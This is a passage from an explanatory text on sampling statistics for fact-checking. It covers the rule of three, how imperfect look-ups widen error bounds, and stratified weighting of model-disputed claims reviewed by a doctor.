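The rule follows from the chance that a random sample contains no errors. If a share q of all entities is wrong, that chance is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup> for a sample of n. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. If none of 60 sampled entities is wrong, the exact upper limit on q is 4.9%. If one is wrong, the limit rises to about 8%.

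The approximation assumes that the sample is a small part of the text. If an article has only 100 names and dates and a check of 60 finds no errors, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about three errors in the other 40.

A program should pick the entities at random, because a person might choose the easiest to look up. The look-ups also need to be reliable. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly warns that a drug trial's report of no side effects means little unless the researchers looked for them thoroughly. If the look-ups would catch only 75% of the errors in the sample, the limit for 60 entities rises from 5% to about 6.7%.

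A checker can also sample some groups more heavily, as Masimov and colleagues did when they chose the claims for the doctor to review. A second model had re-examined 300 accepted claims and disputed 11 of them. The doctor reviewed all 11, plus 89 of the other 289 chosen at random, and found 3 errors among the disputed claims and 2 among the rest. Counting 5 errors in 100 would overstate the error rate, because the disputed claims were overrepresented. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives

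> (11/300) × (3/11) + (289/300) × (2/89) ≈ 3.2%

with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. For names and dates, the groups could be obscure people and well-known ones. Sixty correct entities drawn from a whole article may include only a handful of obscure names, so they say little about the error rate among those names. A separate sample of the obscure ones would give them a limit of their own.
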